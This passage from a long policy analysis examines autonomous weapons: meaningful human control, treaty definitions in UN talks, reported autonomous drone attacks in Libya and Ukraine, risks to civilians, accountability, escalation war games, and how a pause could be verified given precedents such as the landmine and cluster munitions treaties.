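Approval is most likely to become a formality in the last component. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy, a Swiss foundation, warned the GGE in its *General Statement* (2024) that people defer to machines more as systems become more autonomous, which could leave control "performative" or "nominal". An officer who spends 20 seconds on each suggestion can approve 180 an hour, but probably few of those approvals involve a decision.

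The definitions make this worse, because all four exclude systems with human intervention. An army could add an approval button to a drone that finds people, tell the operator to press it every time, and argue that the drone is no longer autonomous. Under the GGE's wording, the drone still counts as autonomous if it is "capable of" attacking without the button. But if engineers design the drone so that it can't attack until the button is pressed, the special rules no longer apply, however little thought the operator gives to pressing it.

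Armies could test whether operators exercise control by planting wrong targets among the system's suggestions during training and counting how many the operators reject. A crew that approves nearly all the wrong targets is not exercising control, even if the manual requires it to. The December draft contained no requirement this specific.

Control works less well as the test for a ban. Human Rights Watch's *Crunch Time on Killer Robots* (2021) proposed prohibiting weapons that "by their nature" operate without meaningful human control, and requiring states to ensure that nobody uses other autonomous weapons without it. Few weapons lack such control by nature. A Harpy released for ten minutes over a known air-defence site is under reasonable control, while the same Harpy searching near a town for hours may not be. Lundgren and Wood cite the researcher Heather Roff, who described meaningful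 human control as a "political concept" for bringing states to the negotiating table. A vague phrase was useful for that, but a court would need to know what the phrase requires.

Sari takes a more precise approach by asking how people and the machine divide the work of verifying a target. The legal duty to verify has four parts: gathering information, judging how reliable it is, deciding whether the law permits an attack, and identifying the particular person or object. Sari argues that the duty continues until a person or the machine has identified the actual target, so a commander cannot complete it when switching the weapon on. The ICRC disagrees and holds that the commander must complete it at that point.

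This division is manageable for a radar, because people can decide in advance that enemy air-defence radars are lawful targets and leave the machine to find one. It is harder with a soldier, because whoever identifies him also has to judge whether he is surrendering. Negotiators would make more progress by asking which of the four tasks a person must perform for each kind of target than by continuing to argue about the word "meaningful".

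### Whether definitions must come first

*Stepping back from the brink* (2021), an article in the *International Review of the Red Cross*, reports that some CCW parties still saw a shared definition as a condition for any progress. There is a reasonable case for that view. A defence ministry cannot work out what it would lose under a treaty until it knows which of its weapons the treaty covers, and a government that has agreed to negotiate may find it embarrassing to withdraw if the treaty turns out to cover most of its weapons.

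Supporters of a treaty reply that a rough description is enough to begin negotiations. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* notes that many delegations took this position during the GGE's work. Ireland told the group in September 2026 that seeking a watertight definition first was "futile", and doubted that one exists.

FLI's preferred precedent is the treaty on cluster munitions, weapons that scatter smaller bombs over an area. Governments began those talks in Oslo in February 2007 by promising to ban those that cause "unacceptable harm to civilians", a phrase that left the banned weapons largely undefined. They settled the details in Dublin in May 2008. The final text exempts a weapon with fewer than ten submunitions if each weighs more than four kilograms, can detect and engage a single target object, and can destroy and deactivate itself electronically.

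This shows that negotiators can agree on a definition late in the process, but doing so was easier for cluster munitions. They could base much of the distinction on weight and the number of bomblets, which a software update does not change. Most of them also wanted a ban, whereas the CCW includes determined opponents who could use an unsettled definition to stall. The exemption is also awkward for campaigners, because the drafters treated a submunition's ability to find its own target as a reason to permit it.

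On the other hand, the definition matters less in a two-tier treaty. The cluster munitions treaty banned every weapon that met its definition, so governments argued hard over the wording. Most weapons that meet a two-tier treaty's definition would face only restrictions, similar to ones many armies already follow, so a government could accept a broad definition without giving up its missile defences.

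The argument for waiting until the weapons are defined is now weaker. The Permanent Representation of Italy to the Conference on Disarmament (2026) announced after the September session that all 128 parties had agreed on "the basic elements for defining" them. The agreement is provisional, since the text leaves room for future understandings. The United States and Russia accepted it in September but still opposed treaty negotiations in November, so the lack of a definition was probably not their main objection.

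India had called a treaty premature for this reason, and is more likely to have meant it. It joined the consensus in September, so other governments can fairly ask what further agreement it needs. India could answer that states have agreed only on what an autonomous weapon is. They have not agreed on which weapons to prohibit beyond those already illegal, and they are unlikely to agree without negotiating.

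## Would autonomous weapons make war less or more dangerous?

Opponents of a treaty say autonomous weapons could strike more accurately than soldiers and spare civilians. Supporters say the weapons will kill the wrong people, leave nobody accountable, start fighting that no government wanted and make mass killing cheap. The argument from human dignity does not depend on these predictions, but much of the remaining debate does. The evidence so far consists of a few attacks, research on how image recognition fails, and a handful of war games.

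### Attacks in which a weapon may have chosen its target

The earliest case comes from Libya's civil war. The UN report accompanying *Letter dated 8 March 2021 from the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2021) describes an offensive near Tripoli in March 2020. Forces of the UN-backed government "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating troops and supply convoys, using drones or lethal autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter. The panel wrote that users had programmed the autonomous weapons to attack without needing a data link to an operator.

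The UN report on Libya did not say that a Kargu-2 drone attacked anyone on its own, or that one killed anybody. *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a teaching case by Rešlová in the ICRC's online casebook, reprints an article in which two specialists disagree about the passage. Zachary Kallenborn thought it "heavily implies" autonomous use. Jack McDonald of King's College London thought the drone could work that way but that nobody outside knew whether it had. Missiles and howitzers were used in the same fighting, so it is hard to attribute deaths to any one weapon. The manufacturer, STM, denied that the drone can strike autonomously, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*, although STM's publicity had advertised machine learning for use against vehicles and people.

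Libya is therefore weak evidence. Stuart Russell nevertheless writes in Issues in Science and Technology that the retreating fighters were hunted down "autonomously", a word the panel did not use. He also considers the attack illegal because the fighters were in full retreat, but retreating soldiers remain lawful targets until they surrender or are too badly hurt to fight.

A claim about Ukraine is more definite but has only one source. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, told *New Scientist* that Ukrainian forces sent ten autonomous quadcopters to the front in 2024. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) summarises their task as destroying anything in a given area. Tom's Hardware reports that piloted drones later inspected the area and that the victims apparently included "a couple of soldiers, one truck".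 If the account is accurate, no person chose those soldiers as targets. Kyiv has not confirmed the test, and Small Wars Journal notes that Ukraine officially does not field weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. Kokhanovskyy also has a commercial reason to advertise what Ukrainian drones can do.

The best-documented case is much more recent. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), which summarises an investigation by *The New York Times*, explains why Ukrainian investigators think the drone was autonomous:

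- Drones of this type carried cameras but had no antenna for contact with an operator.
- The drone flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals.
- Investigators found a small commercial computer, made by Nvidia, inside the drones. Nobody had encrypted its memory, which held pictures of the terrain and code showing what kinds of object the drone had learned to attack.

People still made the most important choice. Operators sent the drone to that particular petrol station, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). Its software was meant to pick the exact object to hit there, reportedly a propane tank, but the drone failed to steer round a building and exploded before reaching a tank. The three people died because the drone navigated badly, and nothing suggests that its software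 mistook them for soldiers. Ruberry's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) reports that experts consider these the first deaths Russia has inflicted without a human in the loop, but that is true only of the last part of the flight.

The investigators all belonged to one side in the war, and the newspaper did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three. But its reporters saw two similar drones and photographed the computer in each, and Nvidia confirmed what it was. This is strong evidence that Russia is using drones that choose their final target, and fairly good evidence that one of them killed civilians. Tegmark could have cited this case to support his November claim about slaughterbots, although the drone was apparently looking for propane tanks, not people.

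The attack also shows how the GGE's definition might lead to disputes. Russia could claim the exception for human-chosen targets, because its operators had picked the petrol station. Ukraine could reply that the software still had to choose what to hit there.

Ukraine is doing similar work. Its former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said that Ukrainian forces are testing systems in Russian-annexed Crimea that select targets independently. Nobody has reported deaths from those tests. Where the two armies use machine vision on a large scale, an operator still chooses the target and the software only tracks it during the final approach. McAuliffe (2026) writes in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones* that fully autonomous drones do not yet dominate the battlefield, but considers it plausible that hundreds or thousands of them will be there within a few years.

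Public evidence of autonomous attacks in Sudan and the Middle East is missing. Deen (2026), in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, mentions Palestine, Lebanon, Iran and civil wars in Africa when describing the spread of autonomous weapons, "particularly drones". He cites at least 19 deaths in Sudan over one weekend, including 10 children, and more than 150 in a single attack, according to a Sudanese official. These figures don't indicate that a drone chose its own target, and pilots fly most armed drones. Attributing every drone death to autonomous weapons overstates the case for a treaty.

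### AI that suggests targets

In the Middle East, the better-documented technology is software that helps people choose targets. Small Wars Journal distinguishes AI-assisted targeting in the Iran war from Ukraine's reported test because, under American practice, a human still decides whether to attack. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) lists Israel's Lavender, which reportedly marks people as suspected militants, among the command systems already in service.

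Russia and Ukraine are building larger networks of this kind. The Dominican Republic Post's *'Attacks will be fully autonomous'* (2026), a reprint of an Al Jazeera report, describes how they work. A drone spots something and sends its location to a shared map, and the software alerts the nearest artillery unit. This can cut the time between finding a target and destroying it to minutes. Both armies say that a commander chooses from options the software presents. Marina Miron of King's College London says it is impossible to verify how far that is true, and that commanders under pressure often do what the AI suggests.

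Deaths that follow a computer's suggestions are awkward for campaigners, although they are not evidence about autonomous weapons. If people approve whatever the computer proposes, putting a person in charge of an autonomous weapon may save fewer lives than campaigners hope.

### Would autonomous weapons spare civilians?

Arkin's case for ethical robots and the American case for precision both need a comparison of how many civilians die when autonomous weapons attack and how many die when soldiers attack similar targets in similar places. No army appears to have published one, and the known attacks are too few for anyone else to make it. Kokhanovskyy made no claim to precision. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," he said, according to Tom's Hardware.

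The claim is most believable for weapons that attack distinctive machines. A Harpy responds to radar emissions, and a child walking down the street does not carry a powerful radar, as Kallenborn points out in the article Rešlová reprints. Even these weapons can hit the wrong target. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen.

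People are much harder to identify. Hitoshi Nasu, a professor of international law, discusses this problem in the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021). Software can learn to recognise uniforms and weapons, but in a civil war the fighters may wear ordinary clothes, and a farmer with a rifle may only be defending his land. A commander can mostly avoid this problem by releasing the weapon only where there are no civilians.

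That does not protect soldiers who are out of the fight. A camera might detect that a soldier has thrown down his gun, but it may miss that he is unconscious or has an internal injury, and some wounded soldiers cannot let go of their weapons. Nasu argues that a commander who uses a weapon knowing it cannot spare such people may in effect be ordering that there be no survivors, which the law forbids.

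The danger an autonomous weapon poses to civilians depends as much on where it is used as on its software. Suppose that a weapon correctly identifies 95% of fighters and 95% of civilians. On a front line where 9,500 of the 10,000 people it scans are fighters, it would target 9,025 fighters and 25 civilians. In a town where only 500 of the 10,000 are fighters, the same weapon would target 475 fighters and 475 civilians. An impressive record at the front would therefore not show that the weapon was safe to use in the town.

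In practice, the software might also be less accurate in the town. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that AI models often perform much worse in conditions unlike those they were trained in, even when the differences would seem irrelevant to a person. They give the example of a targeting model trained in forests that misidentifies vehicles in deserts. Engineers who keep adjusting a model to pass tests in one setting can make it worse elsewhere without noticing. In 2021, Kallenborn cited a study in which changing a single pixel altered what a system recognised. Image recognition has improved a great deal since then, but an enemy will always be looking for new ways to fool it.

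An army may not insist on solving these problems. Russell writes that a weapon that works 80% of the time is good enough by military standards, whereas nobody would accept a self-driving car that worked only that often. An attacker who misses can try again, so an army may accept far less accuracy than is needed to keep civilians safe.

Russell also argues, in Issues in Science and Technology, that the precision argument assumes armies will use autonomous weapons much as they now use piloted drones. Even if the weapons are accurate, more civilians could die if more groups use them, more often and in less clear situations. For example, 1,000 attacks that each have a 4% chance of killing a civilian would kill about 40. If the chance falls to 2% but there are 5,000 attacks, the number rises to about 100.

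The total number of deaths could also fall, depending on what the weapons replace. Nasu asks why a selective autonomous weapon should be less humane than long-range artillery, which hits people in groups and causes more incidental harm. An army that stopped shelling towns and used accurate drones there might well kill fewer people, but nobody has shown that an army would make that switch. There is no evidence that weapons that target people would spare civilians. The evidence that they would do worse than soldiers is weak, because it comes mainly from known faults in AI rather than from a record of attacks.

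### Who answers for a mistake

Campaigners say there is an accountability gap when an autonomous weapon kills a civilian because its software misread the scene. Prosecutors know whom to charge when a soldier deliberately shoots a civilian, but in this case the operator may only have switched the weapon on, the commander may have followed the manual, and the manufacturer's product may have passed every test.

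Nasu denies that autonomous weapons create an accountability gap. He argues that commanders are always accountable for the weapons they use and that states must ensure their forces respect the law. Russell reports a similar reply from supporters of the weapons, who say that the people launching an attack can still be guilty of criminal intent or criminal negligence, and that the weapons create no new gap between the two.

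The reply works in most cases. Whoever aimed a drone at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia is responsible for that decision, whatever the software did at the end. The reply is less convincing for an honest accident, because the law of war crimes mostly punishes deliberate or reckless acts, and rarely ordinary carelessness. If a well-tested weapon makes a fatal mistake about once in a thousand attacks, and careful commanders use it a thousand times, somebody will probably be wrongly killed without anyone having committed a crime. The family could then seek compensation only from the state, which owes it only if the attack broke the law. A similar gap in responsibility exists when a guided missile malfunctions.

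Finding out what happened may be the bigger difficulty. A weapon without a data link may leave no operator's log or video, which Small Wars Journal says would make violations harder to prove and easier to deny. Kallenborn adds that a Kargu-2 attacking by itself would look exactly like one under manual control. The drones at Zaporizhzhia left unusually good evidence, because investigators could read the drones' memory to find out what kinds of target the software was looking for. They cannot rely on that, because Russia could encrypt the memory of the next ones. A rule requiring autonomous weapons to record their decisions would help, at least in states that wanted to comply.

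Both sides have strong legal arguments about accountability but very little evidence. No court is known to have tried anyone over an autonomous weapon's mistake, so nobody knows whether such prosecutions would fail.

### Could autonomous weapons start or widen a war?

The fear is mainly of inadvertent escalation, in which one side deliberately does something that provokes the other more than it meant to. Laird (2020), in *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation*, describes four ways this could happen between the United States and Russia:

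- **Fear of a sudden attack.** A state that expects to lose its forces within minutes may decide to strike first.
- **Loss of political control.** Machines could fight faster than leaders can consult each other or look for a way out.
- **A threat to nuclear forces.** Laird imagines NATO swarms destroying air defences and command posts in Kaliningrad, a Russian territory on the Baltic, during a conventional war. Russia's nuclear forces rely on some of the same networks, so Moscow might think that NATO was trying to disarm it and use its nuclear weapons while it still could.
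- **Misread signals.** A diplomat might recognise a lull in the fighting as an offer to talk. A machine programmed to exploit every opportunity might treat it as a chance to attack.

CNAS (2021) adds that wars could become harder to end once commanders had handed control to machines to keep up with the enemy.

RAND, an American research organisation, examined some of these dangers in a war game, which Wong and colleagues reported in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). Players in a conflict involving crewed and uncrewed forces decided how much autonomy to give their systems, and some changed the settings to signal resolve. FLI's guide for diplomats quotes the main finding, that the speed of autonomous systems "did lead to inadvertent escalation in the wargame". Wong and colleagues also concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding an enemy's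 signals, especially signals of de-escalation, and that crewed forces may deter an enemy better than uncrewed ones.

RAND called the report exploratory and recommended more games with other scenarios. Yuna Wong, its lead author, explained in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that a good game raises questions about what just happened and leads players to insights they had not thought of. A single game cannot show how likely its outcome is. Even if such a crisis escalated in only one of every 20 games, there would be a 5% chance of seeing it happen in the first. To measure what autonomy adds, researchers would have to play the same crisis many times, with and without autonomous forces. FLI can cite RAND's game to show that experts found a way for fast machines to cause escalation, but not that they usually would.

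Uncrewed forces can also calm a crisis. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, and President Trump called off a retaliatory strike because killing an estimated 150 people seemed disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. That drone was remotely operated and not a weapon, but losing an autonomous weapon might give leaders the same reason to hold back.

Several newer games have studied AI that advises or replaces leaders, which is a different subject:

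- *Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared 107 national security experts with language models in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The two made similar choices overall but differed significantly in some respects.
- The National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024) pitted a team playing China against two versions of the US National Security Council, one led by AI and one by humans. The China team backed down against the humans, who seemed readier to fight. Against the AI, which signalled that it wanted to minimise confrontation, it attacked the Taiwanese-held islands of Kinmen and Matsu. Americans played China, so the result may reveal more about how Americans imagine Chinese leaders.
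- League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, had AI players act as two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute. They concluded that nobody yet knows what causes AI to escalate.

In the second game, the war started after the AI had been too cautious. Simmons-Edler and colleagues suggest the opposite could also happen, with an autonomous border patrol mistaking warning shots for an attack and firing back. But none of the three games tested weapons like that, so they add little to RAND's finding.

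The evidence on escalation is therefore weak, but the reasoning is persuasive enough to justify precautions, particularly where rival ships and aircraft operate close together and a false alarm could start a fight between nuclear powers. Breaking Defense reported in 2024 that experts who played a game run by CNAS and the Hoover Institution concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt safety rules for drones and unmanned ships even if China rejected or broke them. Such rules are an exception to the argument that a state loses by restraining itself alone, because a navy benefits from avoiding accidental collisions even when its rival is careless.

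### Are small autonomous weapons weapons of mass destruction?

Russell regards the debate about accuracy as a distraction, and thinks campaigners made a strategic mistake by concentrating on accidental targeting. His main fear is deliberate killing on a huge scale. Every rifle or piloted drone needs a human operator, so anyone planning a massacre has to find enough people to take part. Autonomous weapons remove that limit, because one person could launch as many as he had. Russell believes that a shipping container could eventually hold a million of the smallest, and he therefore calls them "cheap, selective, scalable weapons of mass destruction". FLI makes the same argument, which *Slaughterbots* popularised.

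Russell thinks autonomous weapons would be more tempting than nuclear ones. They could pick out people of a certain age, sex or ethnic group and leave the city standing. An attacker could also go from ten deaths to 100,000 by small steps, without crossing a line that would obviously alarm the world.

Russell worries that autonomous weapons would not need large teams of human operators. He is right that they would not, and many who want these weapons agree, but they see this as a military advantage. According to Laird, American planners hope for swarms of hundreds or thousands of cheap, expendable machines, and expect to save money by no longer needing large teams of pilots.

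But an attacker without pilots still has to obtain the weapons, get them to their targets and make them work. One of the two Ukrainian cases involved ten drones and the other about six. At Zaporizhzhia some failed to explode, and the one that killed people missed its target. Russell mentions displays in which more than 3,000 quadcopters fly in formation. These show that computers can coordinate large numbers of drones, but the quadcopters fly planned routes and nobody is trying to shoot them down.

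Jamming is less reliable against drones that do not need a pilot. Several armies are developing or using other defences that can destroy small drones, such as guns, interceptors and lasers. But these mostly protect troops and bases, so the civilians Russell worries about would have the least protection.

Supply mainly limits how many weapons an attacker can get. Export controls have not stopped Russia from getting the Nvidia computer, which costs a few hundred dollars. The Insider reports that Ukraine found one in a Russian cruise missile. Nvidia says it does not sell the computer in Russia and cannot trace every resale. A few such computers are evidently easy to buy, but an arsenal of a million weapons would need factories, explosives and a great deal of money. A government could build such an arsenal long before a terrorist group could, and other governments might notice it being built.

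There is strong evidence that autonomy can let an attacker use drones without a pilot for each one, but no evidence that anyone can use it to kill on the scale of a nuclear weapon. Nobody is known to have an autonomous arsenal that would count as a "weapon of mass destruction", and smaller attacks by armed groups are a more immediate worry.

Russell's argument suggests a narrower rule. In late 2019 Tegmark brought together supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons at his house in Boston, and they considered a minimum size and explosive payload for such weapons. This would have ruled out small weapons for killing people but let the major powers keep their autonomous submarines, tanks and fighter aircraft. The precedent was the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which banned explosive projectiles weighing less than 400 grams. Russell considers such a limit better than nothing, but he expects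 manufacturers would push against it, a black market would develop, and governments would come to accept that machines may decide whom to kill.

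## Could a pause be verified, and would it work without the military powers?

Two rivals can escape an arms race by both pausing if each can see that the other has stopped. This is hard to see with autonomous weapons because their autonomy is mostly in the software. Jürgen Altmann, a retired German physicist who has studied disarmament since the 1980s, finds it striking that people debating these weapons have paid so little attention to the problem. He also warns, in *Verification Is Possible* (2024), that governments have sometimes called an agreement unverifiable as a pretext for rejecting it.

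### One drone, inspected three times

Suppose a state has promised to suspend autonomous weapons, and an inspector visits one of its bases to examine a camera drone that cannot fire until an operator approves the target. The inspector can see the drone's antenna and the operator's console, and watch a test in which the drone finds a target and waits for permission. Access to the software would let the inspector confirm that the drone needs that permission, but Altmann expects armed forces to refuse such access as far too intrusive.

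Suppose inspectors examine an armed drone that needs a person's approval to attack, and a month later engineers install an update that removes this requirement. The antenna, camera and computer are the same, so a second inspection of the hardware would find nothing. Reading the software again might not help either. Wallach pointed out in Communications of the ACM that the difference may be a few lines of code, which a state could remove before an inspection and put back afterwards. Altmann agrees that no inspection can confirm in advance that an armed drone will be unable to attack autonomously.

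The third inspection follows an attack. Wreckage, video and witnesses can establish what the drone hit, but they seldom show whether anyone approved the strike, because the damage looks the same either way. The Zaporizhzhia drones were an exception, because without an antenna they could not have received anyone's approval. An inspector can therefore sometimes prove that a drone acted alone, but a working antenna does not prove that a person was in charge.

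A pause on autonomous weapons would be harder to verify than limits on nuclear missiles were. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes two Soviet missiles that looked identical from outside, although the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned only one of them. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons their warheads gave off. There is no equivalent measurement for what a neural network will do, and a software update can change its behavior.

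For this reason Altmann would have preferred a ban on all uncrewed armed vehicles, since inspectors can see bomb bays and gun mounts. He accepts that it is too late for such a ban, because around 40 countries already own armed drones and will not give them up.

### Sealed records of each attack

If nobody can check the weapon beforehand, inspectors could check the attack afterwards. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, a paper for ICRAC, proposed a way to do this without giving away military secrets:

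1. The control station records what the operator saw, the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and the identities of the operator and the commander.
2. A device called a "glass box", so named because its design is public, computes a short code called a hash from this recording and stores it with the time. Changing the recording even slightly would produce a different hash, and nobody can work back from the hash to the recording.
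3. The station sends the hash to a second glass box on the drone, which also notes when the weapon fired.
4. An international organisation collects the hashes. The armed forces keep the recordings.
5. Some months later, when the recording is no longer useful to an enemy, the organisation asks to see it and computes the hash again. If the two hashes match, nobody has altered the recording since the attack.

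Drones that destroy themselves when they attack would first send their information to the control station. Altmann expects the extra cost to be negligible compared with the cost of the weapons. That is plausible for large drones, but less so for cheap quadcopters that armies use up in large numbers.

Inspectors would not need to examine every attack to have a good chance of catching a government that cheats repeatedly. Suppose that a state makes 1,000 drone attacks in a year, ten of them without human approval. If inspectors pick 50 attacks at random, they have about a 40% chance of including at least one of the ten. If they pick 200, the chance is almost 90%.

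The scheme's main weakness is that the calculation assumes every attack has a record. A state could keep a second fleet of drones without glass boxes and deny that their attacks were its own. The recordings also cannot show that an operator thought about the decision, because an operator who approves everything the computer suggests would leave a flawless recording. Gubrud and Altmann admit that it is difficult even to prove that a command came from a particular person.

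The most serious gap is that the records begin with an attack, so they would contain nothing about software that a government prepared during the pause. Altmann says researchers still need to study ways of cheating and test the whole method, starting with simulations.

The scheme also suits a stricter rule than the one most states now discuss, because it checks whether a person ordered each attack. A two-tier treaty would allow some attacks that nobody individually ordered. For those, the sealed record would have to contain the target profile, the limits on time and area, and the image that triggered the strike. Armies would be more reluctant to hand over these details, but the image would make a ban on targeting people fairly easy to check, because it would show whether the weapon had fired at a person or a vehicle.

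### Declarations, reviews, exports and investigations

States could also declare their remotely controlled weapons. Altmann suggests that they exchange photographs and dimensions, as European states have done for tanks, and allow foreign observers at military exercises. The declarations would reveal nothing about software, but investigators could compare them with wreckage, and a government would have to explain any drone it had not declared. Observers could look for signs of autonomy, such as reactions too fast for a person or a swarm that splits into more groups than its operators could handle.

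If a state shared its weapons reviews, other governments would learn how it tests its weapons, but the state would choose what to share, and a review covers only the version its lawyers examined. The hash from Gubrud and Altmann's scheme could partly remedy this. The state could deposit a hash of the approved software with a neutral body, and anyone who captured a drone with readable memory could then check whether it was running that version. The state would not have to reveal any code, which should satisfy governments such as Türkiye that refuse to share it.

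Controls on manufacturers and exports work better, because sales involve contracts, shipments and advertising. But they do little about weapons that a state builds for itself from commercial parts. Gubrud and Altmann expected states to find it hard to hide the large-scale testing that powerful autonomous weapons require. That may be true of big swarms, but Ukraine's reported test of ten autonomous quadcopters in 2024 apparently stayed out of the press until 2026. Gubrud and Altmann also wanted national laws requiring soldiers and citizens to report violations, and reports from engineers may well be an inspector's best source of information.

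The landmine and cluster munitions treaties rely heavily on campaigners to investigate attacks and publish an annual monitor for each treaty. This works because anybody can photograph an unexploded mine in a field. An attack leaves less evidence of whether the weapon was acting autonomously, and the army that controls the battlefield decides who may search it.

| Method | In a moratorium of a few years | In a permanent treaty |
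|---|---|---|
| Sealed attack records | Voluntary trials, with a trusted go-between holding the hashes | Compulsory, with inspectors and registered drones |
| Declarations and observers | Possible almost at once | Regular, with a right to visit bases |
| Shared weapons reviews | Possible, but each state chooses what to show | Common tests and deposited software hashes |
| Controls on makers and exports | Governments can suspend licences | Criminal penalties for companies |
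| Investigation after use | UN panels, journalists and campaigners | A standing body with a right of access |

A short moratorium would have to rely on existing institutions. The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1993, but its inspectorate did not begin work until 1997, so a two-year pause could easily expire before a new inspectorate was ready. Such a pause should therefore concentrate on exports, open deployment and use, which outsiders have some chance of noticing. Gubrud and Altmann similarly proposed that states first declare that they renounce the weapons, to "buy time", and work out detailed limits and checks later.

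Verification need not be perfect, and states have often done without it. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) examined 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 and found that almost 40% had no oversight. States have largely stopped making agreements with independent inspection. They concluded 17 in the 1990s and none in the following decade, and New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor. Russia and the United States are unlikely to accept inspections of drone software when they no longer have inspections of nuclear missiles.

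### How earlier agreements fared

Past agreements offer some guidance on whether a pause could work with weak verification or without the main powers. The table compares five of them.

| Agreement | Was the weapon useful? | Could others see cheating? | Did the major powers join? | Did behaviour change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear test moratorium, 1958 | Very | Large tests, but not all small underground ones | All three states then testing | Yes, for almost three years |
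| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Doubtful | Hardly | Yes | The Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme |
| Protocol on blinding lasers, 1995 | Slightly | Use, yes | Yes | Yes |
| Landmine treaty, 1997 | Yes | Use, yes | No | Yes among members, partly elsewhere |
| Cluster munitions treaty, 2008 | Yes | Use, yes | No | Yes among members, little among users outside |

**The protocol on blinding lasers** has the best record. Scharre and Lamberth say the ban has worked "remarkably well to date", and Gubrud and Altmann point out that states respect it although it has no compliance measures. But armies gave up very little, because they had other ways to disable an enemy soldier and could keep lasers for measuring distances and guiding bombs. The protocol is therefore good evidence that states will renounce a cruel weapon they do not much want. Sauer warned in his article for the Arms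 Control Association that the comparison "carries only so far" because autonomy has more military value.

The Biological Weapons Convention is the worst precedent for a pause that relies on trust. The Soviet Union helped create the convention and joined it, then expanded its biological weapons programme behind a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments were suspicious but got detailed evidence only when a senior scientist defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992. In the earlier example of a ten-year pause, a cheat came out ahead by hiding for more than five years, and the Soviet Union hid its programme for about 14 years after the convention took effect.

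Even a right to inspect, which the convention lacks, does not guarantee inspections. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention may demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspected cheat, but none has ever taken place, as *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes. Autonomous weapons are hard to police for the same reasons as biological weapons, because both depend on civilian science and a small team can do a great deal in secret. Armies expect autonomous weapons, unlike biological ones, to be useful in ordinary battles, so the temptation to cheat is probably greater.

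**The nuclear test moratorium** lapsed, but it also led to a treaty. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in November 1958 while they negotiated, with no treaty or inspectors in place. At the end of 1959 President Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume, though it did not do so at once. France, which was outside the arrangement, tested its first bomb in 1960. On 1 September 1961 the Soviet Union began a long series of tests, which it had plainly prepared during the pause and which included the largest nuclear explosion in history.

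The moratorium restrained three rival governments for almost three years, although it did not prevent them from preparing to resume testing. Two years after it ended, they signed a treaty banning nuclear tests everywhere except underground. They left out underground tests because small explosions were hard to tell from earthquakes at a distance, and they could not agree on how many inspections to allow. The treaty therefore covered the tests each side could detect without entering the other's territory.

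A moratorium on autonomous weapons would be at least as easy to leave as one on nuclear tests, and violations would be far harder to detect. A nuclear explosion in the atmosphere spreads fallout around the world, whereas a drone that fires without human approval looks like any other drone. The nuclear precedent supports starting with activities that outsiders can see, even if that leaves some of the most worrying work unrestricted.

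### The states that left

The landmine and cluster munitions treaties are the closest models for a rule that the United States, Russia and China would not join. Both treaties have recently lost members located near Russia.

Lithuania gave notice in September 2024 that it would leave the cluster munitions treaty, and its withdrawal took effect on 6 March 2025. Counter-IED Report's *Lithuania's departure from the Convention on Cluster Munition creates dangers* attributes the decision to insecurity over Russia's war in Ukraine. SIPRI, the Stockholm research institute, calls Lithuania's withdrawal the first by any state from a humanitarian arms control treaty. Human Rights Watch (2025) reported that at least 47 countries condemned the decision, but Lithuania did not reverse it.

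Five countries then left the landmine treaty:

- Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania on 27 December 2025
- Finland on 10 January 2026
- Poland on 20 February 2026

Finland gave notice of withdrawal on 10 July 2025 and Poland on 20 August. Withdrawal takes six months, so Finland's would take effect first, although SIPRI gives the two dates the other way round. According to the United Nations, all five withdrawing states cited the change in their security since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

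Finland is already replacing the roughly one million landmines it destroyed after joining the mine ban treaty in 2012. It plans to buy one million for €100 million, with contracts by late 2027 and production from 2028, according to *Finland's Landmine U-Turn Raises Questions About Its Global AI Control Push* (Zaghloul, 2026).

Ukraine could not leave in the same way, because a withdrawal from the treaty does not take effect while the departing state is at war. It instead announced that it was suspending the treaty until the war ends. Landmine Monitor (2025), the campaigners' annual survey, calls this unlawful, and Canada and the UN also say the treaty does not allow it. Ukraine's foreign ministry argues that Russia's mass use of mines has created "an asymmetric advantage for the aggressor", according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026).

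If Russia ignored a pause on autonomous weapons, Ukraine would have much the same complaint about it. A clause against leaving in wartime would not solve this, because Ukraine has shown that a government fighting for survival will find a way around one. Such a clause might also discourage nervous states from joining. Ukraine would find it much easier to accept a pause that included Russia, but Russia rejects even a moratorium on development.

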